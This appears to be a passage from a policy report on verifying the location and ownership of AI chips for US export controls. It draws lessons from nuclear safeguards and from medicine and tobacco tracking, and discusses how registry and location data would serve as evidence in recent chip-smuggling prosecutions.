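Chips are also harder to track. A reactor stays in place and its fuel moves only a few times, mostly on plans made well in advance, whereas a server can pass through several resellers in several countries before anyone switches it on. The IAEA handles scattered users of small amounts of nuclear material by grouping many locations into one "catch-all" accounting area, and it makes at most one routine inspection a year where the amounts are small. BIS could treat companies with only a few servers similarly. But smugglers already use shell companies that each buy a modest number of chips, and lighter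 checks on small owners would give them another reason to do so.

### Inspectors first or pings first

Researchers who have looked at checking AI chips mostly accept the nuclear safeguards approach of starting with a declaration and then monitoring what it lists, but they disagree about what should do the monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty. Owners would report their chips, or monitors would record them at the factory. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This is close to the IAEA's method, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. They are more cautious about on-chip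 location checks, which they think probably need chips whose keys are harder to extract.

Avellar and Grunewald would reverse this order, starting with location checks and keeping inspectors in reserve. They want methods that BIS could introduce within about a year without a treaty, with companies doing much of the work.

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different opponents. Scher and Thiergart assume a well-funded government is trying to cheat, and such a government might well manage to copy keys. A shell company that wants to resell a few hundred servers would probably find that much harder. Avellar and Grunewald's ordering therefore seems better for export controls, at least until smugglers learn to copy keys cheaply. It also suits an agency that has no general right to put cameras in other people's data centres.

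Scher and Thiergart also draw a different lesson from the one the IAEA drew after Iraq. They would monitor both the chip supply chain and secret data centres, but concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain because they expect it to be more reliable. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and improvements in distributed training will let several small ones work together as one large one, whereas the supply chain is narrow at the manufacturing end. This approach is reasonable for new chips that monitors can follow from the factory, but it helps less with the hundreds of thousands that may already be in China.

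Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test these methods before an international AI agreement has to rely on them. With nuclear material, governments signed the treaty first and discovered the gap in the checks about twenty years later.

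## Lessons from tracking medicines and tobacco

Medicines and cigarettes, like AI chips, pass through several private companies between the factory and the user. The United States requires companies to put a code on every pack of prescription medicine and record each sale. The European Union has its own coding systems for medicines and tobacco. The packs can't transmit their location, so these systems show how much filed records can achieve without location checks.

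### American medicines

Congress passed the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in 2013 so that companies could trace prescription medicines from the factory to the pharmacy. Each pack carries a barcode containing a product number, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, according to Freyr's *DSCSA final compliance deadline for small dispensers*.

When a pack changes owner, the seller gives the buyer a record of the sale and a statement that, among other things, the seller didn't knowingly ship an illegitimate product. This is very close to a transfer report, except that it goes to the buyer instead of the government. There is no central database, so if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, wants the history of a suspect pack, it has to ask the companies for their parts of it.

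A pharmacy that suspects a pack is fake can ask the manufacturer whether it issued the pack's serial number. This check detects invented numbers but not numbers copied from real packs, because it doesn't show whether another pack has the same number.

The last stage of the law requires companies to exchange these records electronically and trace individual packs. It was due to take effect on 27 November 2023, but the FDA gave companies a one-year "stabilization period" to finish and repair their systems (*Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions*, 2024). In June 2024, the agency gave small pharmacies until 27 November 2026. That October, it granted larger companies extensions, which ran out in stages during 2025. On 6 August 2026, the FDA extended the small pharmacies' exemption again, to 27 November 2027, according to *A Refill on Relief* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

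Thirteen years after Congress passed the Act, the smallest pharmacies are still exempt from its last stage. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* explains that the agency needs more time to finish assessing them, publish the results for comment and hold a public meeting. NCPA, an association of independent pharmacists, reports in *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) that more than 500 small pharmacies and other dispensers answered the agency's survey. Small dispensers must already buy from authorised sellers, investigate suspect packs and keep access to the sales records. *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers*, from the wholesaler Morris & Dickson, lists what they must add by the new deadline, including electronic exchange of those records and tracing of individual packs.

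The delays have come from getting thousands of companies' computers to exchange records, which has been harder than printing the codes. Small companies have had the most trouble. A chip registry should be quicker to set up, because each reseller would deal with only one central system and handle far fewer items. But many resellers would be small foreign companies, which BIS can't supervise as closely as the FDA can American pharmacies.

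BIS might also come under pressure to exempt small resellers. The FDA's exemption covers pharmacies whose owners have 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians. Mondaq's *FDA Extends DSCSA Exemption For Small Pharmacies Through November 27, 2027* notes that this counts staff across the whole company that owns the pharmacy, so a large pharmacy chain can't qualify by counting each shop separately. BIS could likewise count all the chips under one parent company, but front companies exist to hide the parent. An exemption would also do more damage for chips than for medicines, because a pharmacy is normally the last company to own a pack of medicine, whereas a small chip reseller is in the middle of the supply chain, where most known smuggling schemes operate.

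### Deactivating a code at the pharmacy

Since February 2019, manufacturers have put a code on each pack of prescription medicine sold in the EU and loaded the code into a shared database. The pharmacist scans the code before handing the pack to a patient. The database confirms that the code is genuine and unused, then deactivates it.

If a counterfeiter copies one real code onto a thousand fake packs, only the first pack that a pharmacist scans will pass. Every later one triggers an alert. The alert doesn't show which pack is genuine, and the first one to pass may have been a fake. The system also can't detect fakes that nobody scans, such as those sold by an illegal website.

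European wholesalers have to check only some packs, such as returned ones, so the database often can't show who owned a pack between the factory and the pharmacy. The American system records the owners but doesn't deactivate a pack's code when a patient gets the medicine. A chip registry would need to record owners and deactivate codes, because BIS wants to know who has each chip and whether a chip reported as scrapped is still running.

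### A code for every cigarette pack

The EU's tobacco system keeps a fuller record of each pack's journey. It began in 2019 with cigarettes and rolling tobacco. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026), it has covered all tobacco products since May 2024. It works as follows:

1. Each company in the trade gets a code for itself and one for each of its facilities, such as a factory or warehouse.
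2. The manufacturer gets pack codes from an issuer that the national government has appointed, and puts one on every pack.
3. Companies scan the packs when they leave the factory and each time they enter or leave a warehouse, until they go to a shop.
4. The scans go to databases run by independent companies, and national authorities and the Commission can search a central copy.

BMJ's *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations* (2025) explains that an investigator should be able to use the code on a tobacco pack to learn when and where the manufacturer made it, how it travelled and which shop it was meant for. The tobacco tracking system held 112 billion codes by February 2023. A registry of 10 million chips would have less than a ten-thousandth as many entries, so the amount of data shouldn't be an obstacle. A $22,500 chip can also bear the cost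 of much more careful checks than a pack of cigarettes can.

Suppose a distributor in Poland reports delivering a case of cigarettes to a local shop, but sells it to a smuggler, who hides it in a lorry bound for France. If French customs officers happen to search the lorry, they can scan a pack and learn which distributor to question. Until then, nothing in the database shows that the cigarettes were diverted. Similarly, if BIS had only the filings for the Johor firm's server, it could not tell whether the server had been diverted until someone found it.

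| | American medicines | EU medicines | EU tobacco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the records | Each seller, for its buyer | The manufacturer, the pharmacy and sometimes wholesalers | Each company that handles the pack before it reaches a shop |
| Where the records are | With each company | In a shared database set up by the industry | In databases run by independent companies |
| Last normal record | Sale to the pharmacy | Pharmacist deactivates the code | Delivery to the shop |

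### Keeping the tobacco industry out

The EU lets drug companies run their shared database under the supervision of national authorities, but it requires tobacco companies to use independent databases. The rules differ because investigators and governments had accused large cigarette makers of supplying smugglers. Philip Morris International settled the EU's claims in 2004 without admitting wrongdoing.

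Philip Morris also developed a tracking system called Codentify, which it licensed to its main competitors. A machine on the production line generated an encrypted code for each pack, and the companies promoted the system to governments as a ready-made way to track cigarettes. Public-health campaigners objected that the industry would control the codes and data meant to show whether its own cigarettes were reaching smugglers. In 2016 Philip Morris sold Codentify to a company called Inexto, but critics weren't satisfied, partly because people who had worked on the system at Philip Morris moved to Inexto.

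The World Health Organization's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, a treaty that took effect in September 2018, requires each country that joins to set up its own tracking system. A country may not delegate its duties under that part of the treaty to the tobacco industry, but it can make the industry pay the costs. The EU and 19 of its member states have joined.

The independence of the EU's system is still disputed. Manufacturers choose and pay the companies that store their data, subject to the Commission's approval, and campaigners say this gives the industry too much influence. The Commission says in its evaluation that EU rules are in line with the treaty.

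Nvidia's incentives are probably closer to a cigarette maker's than to a drug company's. A fake medicine takes a sale from the drug company and can ruin its reputation, so the company has good reason to want an accurate database. A smuggled H100 is a genuine chip that Nvidia has already been paid for. Nvidia risks penalties and tighter export rules if too many of its chips reach China, but it also risks losing sales if its own records show that they do. The treaty's rule would suggest letting Nvidia pay for a chip registry and supply the factory data, while someone else keeps the record of later owners.

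Excluding the manufacturer completely would be impractical for chips, since Nvidia issues their keys. European customs officers also still rely on cigarette makers. They told the European Court of Auditors that manufacturers' expertise was valuable for judging whether seized cigarettes were genuine (*Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU*, 2026). But about half of the member states have voluntary cooperation agreements with manufacturers, and these are generally secret. In the four countries the auditors visited, even the customs authorities didn't know what the agreements contained. The auditors worry that such agreements could steer enforcement towards the problems that matter most to the manufacturers.

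The EU also has binding agreements, lasting until 2030, under which British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco pay the EU and its member states. Some of these payments depend on seizures of the companies' genuine cigarettes. A similar charge for each smuggled chip would give Nvidia a direct reason to vet its customers. However, a cigarette maker that pays only for genuine products has a reason to claim that seized ones are counterfeit. It would be easier to tell whether a seized chip is genuine, because anyone can check its signature against Nvidia's published certificates.

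### Has tracking reduced smuggling?

Six years after the EU's tobacco tracking system started, BMJ noted that no report on its effectiveness had appeared. The Commission's evaluation followed in April 2026. According to the trade body ITSA, it concluded that tracking had strengthened the legal supply chain by showing authorities where packs went, from the factory to the last company before the shop. This greater visibility doesn't establish that smuggling has fallen. According to Agence Europe's *Tobacco control framework must evolve to respond to market developments*, the evaluation also listed stronger tracking as a priority for new legislation. Table.Media's *Tobacco control* (2026) reports that the Commission's own scrutiny board had rated the evaluation "negative", although most of the document concerns health and advertising.

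The European Court of Auditors examined the EU's work against illicit tobacco between 2023 and 2025 and found no comprehensive assessment of whether that work was effective and no reliable, independent estimate of the size of the illicit market. Only four of the countries that answered its survey had official data for such an estimate, while others relied on studies paid for by the industry.

The best-known of these is an annual report by the consulting firm KPMG for Philip Morris International. According to Eunews, the latest report estimates that people in the EU smoked 42 billion illicit cigarettes in 2025, 7% more than in 2024 and 10% of all the cigarettes they smoked. The auditors advise caution with KPMG's figures, and *Parallel tobacco markets* (2026), by the Finnish anti-smoking group Suomen ASH, disputes the method. Cigarette makers benefit from a high estimate because they can use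 it to argue against higher taxes.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that tracking failed, because smuggling might have grown faster without it. All EU countries started tracking cigarettes at the same time, so researchers can't compare EU countries with and without the system. The pandemic disrupted travel within a year of the launch, and gangs moved production from Ukraine into the EU to be closer to their customers. Tax differences between countries also affect how profitable smuggling is. Nobody has separated the effect of tracking from all of these other factors.

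KPMG's figures suggest a limit on what tracking could have achieved. Counterfeits have grown from less than 1% of EU cigarette consumption to more than 5% in twenty years, and now make up about half of the illicit total. They came from illegal factories that don't report to the tracking system. Gangs can recover the cost of a factory within weeks, according to the auditors, and a typical factory operates for two to four months. EU tracking rules don't cover raw tobacco or cigarette machines. Spanish police closed a factory in 2023 that had about 3 million packs of counterfeit cigarettes. Chip smugglers can't make their own H100s, so a registry could cover a much larger share of what they sell.

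Seizures are an even poorer measure. The EU's anti-fraud office helped seize just over 427 million illicit cigarettes worldwide, according to its 2025 report. A higher number the next year could mean more smuggling or better policing. The auditors also noticed that genuine cigarettes had become less common among seizures relative to counterfeits. Manufacturers may now control their supply chains better, but growth in illegal factories would have the same effect.

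Investigators also have to use the data. The auditors checked ten seizures in each of the four countries and found evidence in only 14 of the 40 cases that officials had cooperated with another member state. These countries have a common legal system for customs and several shared databases, but BIS would be asking for help from governments that may not support American export controls.

### From packs to chips

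Medicine and cigarette companies save time by nesting their codes. A case of cigarettes typically holds 500 packs, and the database links each pack's code to the code on the case. A warehouse worker can then record the arrival of all 500 packs with one scan. A database of AI chips could similarly link a server's code to the codes of its eight chips.

Scanning a case of cigarettes shows only that the case arrived. If someone opens the case and replaces half of the packs, the database will still list the original 500. The problem is bigger with servers, because engineers may open a server many times to replace parts, while a case of cigarettes normally stays closed until a wholesaler or shop unpacks it. A registry should therefore accept a single scan for all the chips in a server only while the server is still boxed.

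Copied codes are easier to deal with on chips. A cigarette code is printed on the pack, so anyone with a camera can copy it. ITSA, which represents the tax-stamp industry and so has an interest in the matter, argues that authorities need secure printed stamps because they can't authenticate a purely digital code. A chip's secret key serves the same purpose as such a stamp. If someone extracted the key, the registry would face the European pharmacist's problem of having two items with the same code and no way to tell from the code alone which is genuine.

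Retiring a chip is harder than retiring a medicine pack. The pharmacist is holding the medicine when the database deactivates its code, and the patient soon uses it up. An owner who reports that a chip has been scrapped may still have it, and an H100 can keep working after the registry marks it as retired. The registry should therefore keep retired chips on file indefinitely and treat any reply from one as a reason to investigate.

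Governments would have to follow the same rules for chips they seize. The auditors found that Romanian law lets the authorities auction seized cigarette machinery without any effective way to monitor what the buyers do with it. A customs service that auctioned smuggled H100s this way would put them back on the market with no registered owner.

Mistakes also last longer in a chip registry. Cigarettes move in one direction and are gone within months, so an error in a pack's record soon stops mattering. Medicines have expiry dates, after which nobody should sell them. Chips have no expiry date and can change owners, buildings and servers for years, and each change could introduce another error. BIS could make each registration lapse after a year unless the owner renewed it with a fresh signature from the chip, which would reveal old mistakes even if the chip had never been sold.

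## Filings and location data as evidence in smuggling cases

Suppose somebody finds the Johor firm's server in Shenzhen. To convict the firm's director of the main American export-control crime, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the server was a controlled item, that somebody exported or transferred it without the required licence, and that the director acted wilfully. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

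Acting wilfully generally means knowing that the conduct is illegal. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't have to prove the defendant knew about the specific licensing rule. Prosecutors still need evidence of what the accused knew. Mondaq's *United States Government Steps Up Prosecutions of Illegal Export of Supercomputing Technologies* describes an indictment alleging that four people knew they needed licences to send chips to China and never sought any.

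| What prosecutors must prove | What a transfer report could add | What location data could add |
|---|---|---|
| The item is controlled | The chip's model and serial number | A signature that identifies the chip |
| Somebody exported or transferred it without a licence | The registered owner and declared site | Evidence that the chip had left that site |
| The accused acted wilfully | A false statement and the name of the person who signed it | Very little |

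Proving that the chips are controlled is usually the easiest part. According to a BIS agent's affidavit (Fox, 2025, *Criminal Complaint*), the rules cover data-centre chips with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, as well as some less powerful ones. An H100 scores nearly 16,000. To prove there was no licence, BIS can search its own records and certify that it never issued one. If the defence objects in time, an official has to testify instead.

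Location data can help prove the export. A fast reply to a landmark in Bangkok would show that a chip wasn't in Johor that day. Proving that a chip was in China is much harder, because a slow reply could have come from almost anywhere. The best evidence would be a fast reply to a landmark close to China. A chip that replied to a Hong Kong landmark within 1 millisecond would be within 150 km of it, where all the land is in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. However, few smugglers would let a chip reply to that landmark.

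Fast replies might help the defence more often. If the Johor firm's chips were still replying from near Singapore, the director would have a good defence against a charge of sending them to China. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors would have to give the defence any such records they held that could affect the verdict.

A false filing can also be a crime in itself. Fox notes that federal law punishes anyone who knowingly files false export information or knowingly fails to file it. Federal law also forbids false statements to the Commerce Department. A registry would extend these duties to resales. If prosecutors couldn't prove who had sent the server to Shenzhen, they might still convict the director of telling BIS that it was in Johor when he knew it wasn't.

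### The replica servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send Super Micro servers to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, from its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor. According to the allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there in a few weeks in spring 2025.

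The men allegedly put out thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. According to the indictment, as reported in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026), at least one auditor never saw them in person and instead received photos and videos from Sun while enjoying entertainment elsewhere at the customer's expense. Some of the replicas later reappeared for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing them, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

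The defendants' encrypted messages may be the most useful evidence of wilfulness. Prosecutors say the defendants used them to discuss where in China the servers should go and how to hide the scheme from Super Micro's compliance team and the US authorities.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang hasn't appeared in court. Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027. Patel (2026) says in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. American courts don't let jurors treat Sun's plea as proof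 of Liaw's guilt. Super Micro isn't a defendant.

A transfer registry alone would probably have contained the alleged lie, listing the South-East Asian company as the owner and its warehouse as the declared site. Photographs wouldn't have been enough to verify the servers, but the auditor could have asked a random sample of them to sign challenges. This would probably have exposed the replicas, because a non-working server can't sign. The auditor would also have needed to time the responses, since somebody could have relayed the challenges to the real servers in China.

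This is all inference, and it assumes the auditor could have insisted on switching on servers that were supposedly in storage. In court, a log of failed checks could have helped show when the servers went missing, but it would have added little evidence of what Liaw knew.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors have charged the suspects in another case with fraud. The case depends on what buyers told their suppliers about servers that prosecutors valued at about $390 million in 2025. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any chips reached China.

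Three executives of the Aperia group of companies allegedly conspired to falsely tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of their servers. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, the alleged false statements date from November 2023 to February 2025. A fourth person, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that he worked for a company called Luxuriate Your Life and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. The investigation began with an anonymous tip.

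The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* reports that prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts on 12 November 2026. According to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which cites Channel NewsAsia, two companies in which Shi held senior posts allegedly bought 917 servers, worth more than $100 million, from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors say the companies had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of crime.

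These are still allegations. The Straits Times reports that Alan Wei, Aperia's former chief executive, and three Aperia companies are contesting every charge against them. Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027. The servers went on to Malaysia, but Singapore's home affairs minister said it wasn't clear whether they stayed there, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*.

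Transfer reports would probably have been much more useful in the Aperia case than in the Super Micro case. If Aperia had reported its 41 sales, investigators could have compared each one with what Aperia had told the servers' supplier. The dates would matter, because a company can honestly intend to keep a server and later change its mind. A resale within days of delivery would be much stronger evidence of a lie than a resale a year later.

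Location data would probably have added less. A Singapore landmark can't reliably distinguish a server in Singapore from one across the border in Johor, and neither location would show whether Aperia had sold it. But the authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and a list of enrolled chips could have shown which ones did.

### Chips labelled as adapters

Fox's affidavit supports a November 2025 complaint against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia technology company with a parent in Beijing. It describes a network that allegedly used false paperwork at almost every stage. In May 2025, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse cover Nvidia's labels with ones for "Sandkyan", which appears to be an invented brand. Export filings for the shipping company that handled the network's goods listed shipments as adapters that required no licence,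 left the export classification blank and named an exporter in Colorado. Agents who visited the exporter's address found a shared office where nobody had heard of the company.

BIS detained about $30 million of equipment. The people expecting it thought the undercover agent had stolen it, and they paid him $1 million to return it. Yuan allegedly sent employees to inspect the equipment before the payment, agreed to tell them not to mention China, and later directed discussions about what false story to give BIS.

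Much of the evidence against Yuan comes from group chats, which can be good evidence of knowledge but may also help the defence. In one message, Yuan asked what to tell the authorities "based on the facts", which his lawyers could use to argue that he wanted an honest answer. The affidavit had to show only probable cause, which is far less than a jury would need to convict. No plea or verdict in his case appears to have been reported.

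Agents already had the New Jersey chips when Yuan allegedly joined the scheme, but a conspiracy charge doesn't require a completed export. Location checks would have been little help with those chips, because they were boxed up in the United States, where they were legal. Enrolled keys might have been very useful, since agents couldn't identify the model of 23 of the baseboards because somebody had altered the labels. Agents could presumably have connected the boards to a working server, had the chips sign a message and looked up their models and last registered owners. However, the last registered owner might have been another company with an empty office.

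None of these three cases appears to depend on location data from a chip, and no other publicly reported prosecution seems to have used it. The nearest precedents involve phones and GPS receivers.

### Transfer reports in court

American courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that one side offers as proof that it is true. A false transfer report largely avoids this problem. Prosecutors would offer the Johor director's report to show that he lied, and his own statements aren't hearsay when the government uses them against him.

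Truthful filings by other companies would need an exception to the hearsay rule. One exception covers records that a company makes as a regular practice, at about the time of the event, using information from someone who knew about it. An Nvidia sales ledger would probably qualify, and an employee could certify it in writing instead of testifying. A separate federal law allows similar certificates for foreign business records in criminal trials, but a reseller in Penang might not want to sign one.

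The exception for public records may be of limited help because private owners would supply most of the information in BIS's registry. The exception could cover BIS's record that it received a report on a certain date, but not the truth of the report. In criminal cases, prosecutors also can't use the exception for what law-enforcement officers observed, so an inspector who found replica servers would normally have to testify.

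### Location logs in court

The hearsay rules apply to statements by people, so courts generally don't treat a machine's automatic output as hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said border agents might have arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a marker at the coordinates of the arrest. A federal appeals court ruled that neither the image nor a marker placed by the software was hearsay.

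Prosecutors would still have to show that the log was genuine and that the system worked. Since 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) has let them do this with a written certificate from a qualified person, such as an engineer who runs the landmarks. They must give the defence notice and a chance to inspect the log and certificate. The certificate establishes only that the log is authentic. The defence can still argue that the log is irrelevant or unreliable, or that a witness must appear in court for cross-examination.

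That last objection might succeed against a report written for the trial. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors couldn't prove a substance was cocaine with laboratory certificates alone, because the defendant had a right to question the analysts. An expert who writes that eight chips left Malaysia would probably have to testify too, even if the raw timings could be admitted without a witness.

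Singapore's rules may be more favourable to location logs. Its Evidence Act lets a court presume that a device which normally produces accurate records did so on the relevant occasion, unless somebody raises a doubt.

### Would the timing method pass?

An American judge would have to decide under Rule 702 whether an expert's methods were reliable before a jury could hear the expert testify about location checks. Judges consider whether anyone has tested a method, how often it goes wrong, and whether other specialists have reviewed it and accept it. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the side calling the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's standards.

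Prosecutors could easily defend the speed-of-light limit. Defence lawyers would do better to question whether the landmark was where its operator said, whether its clock worked and whether somebody had copied the chip's key. Prosecutors currently have few published tests to cite in reply, and neither the H100 prototype nor Alpay and Alpay's measurements provide an error rate for the complete method. A test with several thousand chips at known sites, some of them run by people trying to cheat, would provide one before courts rely on the method in criminal cases.

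Courts have accepted imprecise location evidence from mobile phones. In *United States v. Hill* (2016), a federal appeals court allowed an FBI agent to testify about which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used, but warned against overstating the method's precision. An expert on chip location should likewise tell jurors that a chip was somewhere within 600 km of Bangkok, rather than mark a single point on a map.

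The federal courts' rules committee has proposed applying Rule 702's standards to some machine-generated evidence that no expert presents. The draft, Rule 707, went out for public comment in August 2025. It would cover evidence that would have to meet Rule 702 if it came from a witness, except the output of simple scientific instruments. A round-trip time might fall under that exception, because it is little more than a stopwatch reading. A software inference from hundreds of readings that a chip had left Malaysia probably wouldn't. Under the usual timetable, the rule couldn't take effect before December 2027, and it might change or fail before then.

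### Keeping the evidence intact

For an expert to be able to check a chip's estimated location years later, the landmark operator would need to save the estimate along with the original challenge, the signed reply, the times of sending and receipt, the landmark's position and the chip's certificate.

The chip's signature covers the challenge but not the time the landmark measured. Somebody could change 4 milliseconds to 40 in the log and the signature would still be valid. The landmark should therefore sign each complete entry immediately, and the operator should send a copy to somebody outside the company. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) allows a qualified person to certify a copy of digital data, normally by showing that its hash matches the original's.

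The operator would also have to keep old logs for years, because prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges. The registry should keep its old entries at least as long. If it replaced the cloud company's name with the Johor firm's after a sale, prosecutors couldn't use it to prove who owned the server on the day it disappeared.

Agents who seize a server should have each chip sign a fresh message as soon as they can safely run the server, and record everyone who handles it afterwards. Courts usually let jurors see evidence despite a small gap in the chain of custody, but the defence can use the gap to argue that the chips in court aren't the ones agents seized.

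### What a slow or silent chip can support

| Evidence | What it could reasonably support |
|---|---|
| One silent chip, or replies too slow to rule out China | A question to the owner |
| A whole shipment that goes silent soon after delivery | Demands for records and an inspection |
| The same silence, plus a filing that other evidence contradicts | Possibly a search warrant |
| A fast reply to a landmark in Hong Kong | Strong evidence that the chip had reached a restricted area, but not of who sent it |

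BIS can ask questions, and in many cases issue subpoenas, without probable cause. A search warrant requires probable cause, which means a fair probability that agents will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. If a few hundred chips in Malaysia failed to report their locations, that might suggest smuggling, but agents would need something else, such as an email or a payment, to link the chips to an office in California. An American warrant also wouldn't let agents search the data centre in Malaysia, so they would need the Malaysian authorities' help.

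A chip's silence falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt that it was smuggled. Even in the hypothetical fleet where honest owners explained most of their silent chips and smugglers explained none, a third of the unexplained chips had not been smuggled.

The evidence could be more useful in civil cases. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving that anyone acted wilfully, and the standard of proof is lower. Shipping records, a false site declaration and a chip's fast reply from the wrong country might be enough, even without the director's messages. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, whichever is greater.

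Location data might also become evidence against the companies that collect it. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers generally aren't liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells their chips on, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them. If Nvidia saw 900 of a reseller's 1,000 chips stop reporting their location and kept supplying the reseller, prosecutors could use Nvidia's logs to argue that it had ignored the warning. This risk gives Nvidia a good reason to investigate chips that stop reporting, but also a reason to avoid collecting the data unless the law requires it.

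## How both records can fail together

Suppose, using invented figures, that transfer reports miss 40% of smuggling schemes and location checks miss 20%. Multiplying these rates gives the share of schemes that both miss only if the two kinds of miss are independent. In that case, out of 1,000 schemes, the location checks would miss 200, and the reports would miss 80 of those, or 8% of the total.

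Now suppose that one cause, such as a chip missing from the registry, defeats both systems in 150 of the 1,000 schemes. The reports still miss 400 schemes in total and the location checks 200, but the overlap is larger:

1. Set aside the 150 schemes that the shared cause hides. That leaves 850.
2. Among those 850, the reports miss 250 (29.4%) and the location checks miss 50 (5.9%).
3. If these remaining misses are independent, both systems miss 850 × 0.294 × 0.059, or about 15 schemes.

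Adding the 15 to the 150 gives 165 schemes, or about 16.5%.

| Out of 1,000 schemes | No shared cause | Shared cause in 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer reports miss | 400 | 400 |
| Location checks miss | 200 | 200 |
| Reports catch, after location checks miss | 120 | 35 |
| Both miss | 80 | 165 |

Neither system has become worse by itself, but the reports are now a much poorer backup because they catch 35 of the 200 schemes that the location checks miss, instead of 120.

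Improving the reports would do little to reduce the number of schemes that get past both systems. If the reports missed half as many of the 850 ordinary schemes, that number would fall only from 165 to 157. Halving the number of schemes with the shared cause would reduce it to 91.

BIS might not notice how many schemes both systems miss. It could estimate the total number of schemes from the overlap between the two systems, much as biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the second case, the reports catch 600 schemes, the location checks catch 800, and 565 appear in both lists. The usual formula gives a total of 600 × 800 / 565, or about 850 schemes. BIS has caught 835, so it would think it had missed about 15 when it had missed 165. Schemes that neither system can detect don't affect the estimate, so BIS would need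 a third source, such as random inspections or informants, to learn about them.

### Chips missing from the list

Both systems depend on the same enrolment list. If a chip isn't on it, BIS doesn't expect a transfer report and no landmark sends a challenge.

Enrolling chips at the factory is the main remedy. This should be cheap for new chips, but everyone else would then depend on Nvidia's list. The factories that make the chips could provide a separate count. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of these factories already have to send BIS quarterly reports about certain chip designers they work for. If the reports included quantities, BIS could compare them with the number of chips Nvidia had enrolled, after allowing for chips that failed testing.

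Older chips are a bigger gap. Nvidia's software offers attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, and American data centres are already retiring H200s. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, reports these retirements. If those chips are resold before anyone enrols them, their new owners could be missing from both systems. BIS could require enrolment before a used chip leaves the country, although tracing its past owners would cost much more per chip than enrolment at the factory.

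Chips that Chinese companies design and make will stay outside both systems. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that implies Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million accelerators comparable to the H200 in 2026. Even a perfect registry of American chips wouldn't show how much computing power China has, though this gap doesn't weaken the case against someone who smuggles an H100.

### Diversion before the first reply

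A chip that disappears on its way to the buyer may have complete sales paperwork, and it can't respond to a landmark server until somebody installs it. Harithas divides smuggling into four stages (buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving the port and transshipment) and identifies 11 tactics smugglers might use. Chips are normally switched off during all four stages.

Besides approved carriers, Harithas wants the US government to certify chip distributors and set up regional units where BIS experts would work with officials on loan from local customs services. Much of the cost of certification would fall on distributors and, through their prices, on honest customers. The regional units would need staff, which BIS lacks. A deadline for each chip's first reply would be cheaper, but BIS would learn of a chip's loss only after the deadline had passed.

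Tang and Tran explain that the H200s licensed for China had to go from Taiwan through an American testing laboratory so that the United States could collect a 25% tariff. Laboratory staff could have enrolled the chips by recording every key before sending them on to their buyers. Sending all exports through such a laboratory would be slow and expensive, though, and the factory could do the same job.

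### One company with both records

Nvidia keeps sales records, issues the chips' keys and writes Fleet Intelligence, the software it will require some overseas cloud companies to use. If it also ran the landmarks, as Avellar and Grunewald propose, one dishonest employee with enough access could falsify both a chip's sale record and its location so that they match. Nvidia's own interests are also a concern. Three days after Nvidia announced the software requirement, senators questioned its chief executive about the company's compliance with export controls, Eastland reports.

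The same problem can arise inside a data centre, where the engineer who keeps the chips online may also prepare the company's filings.

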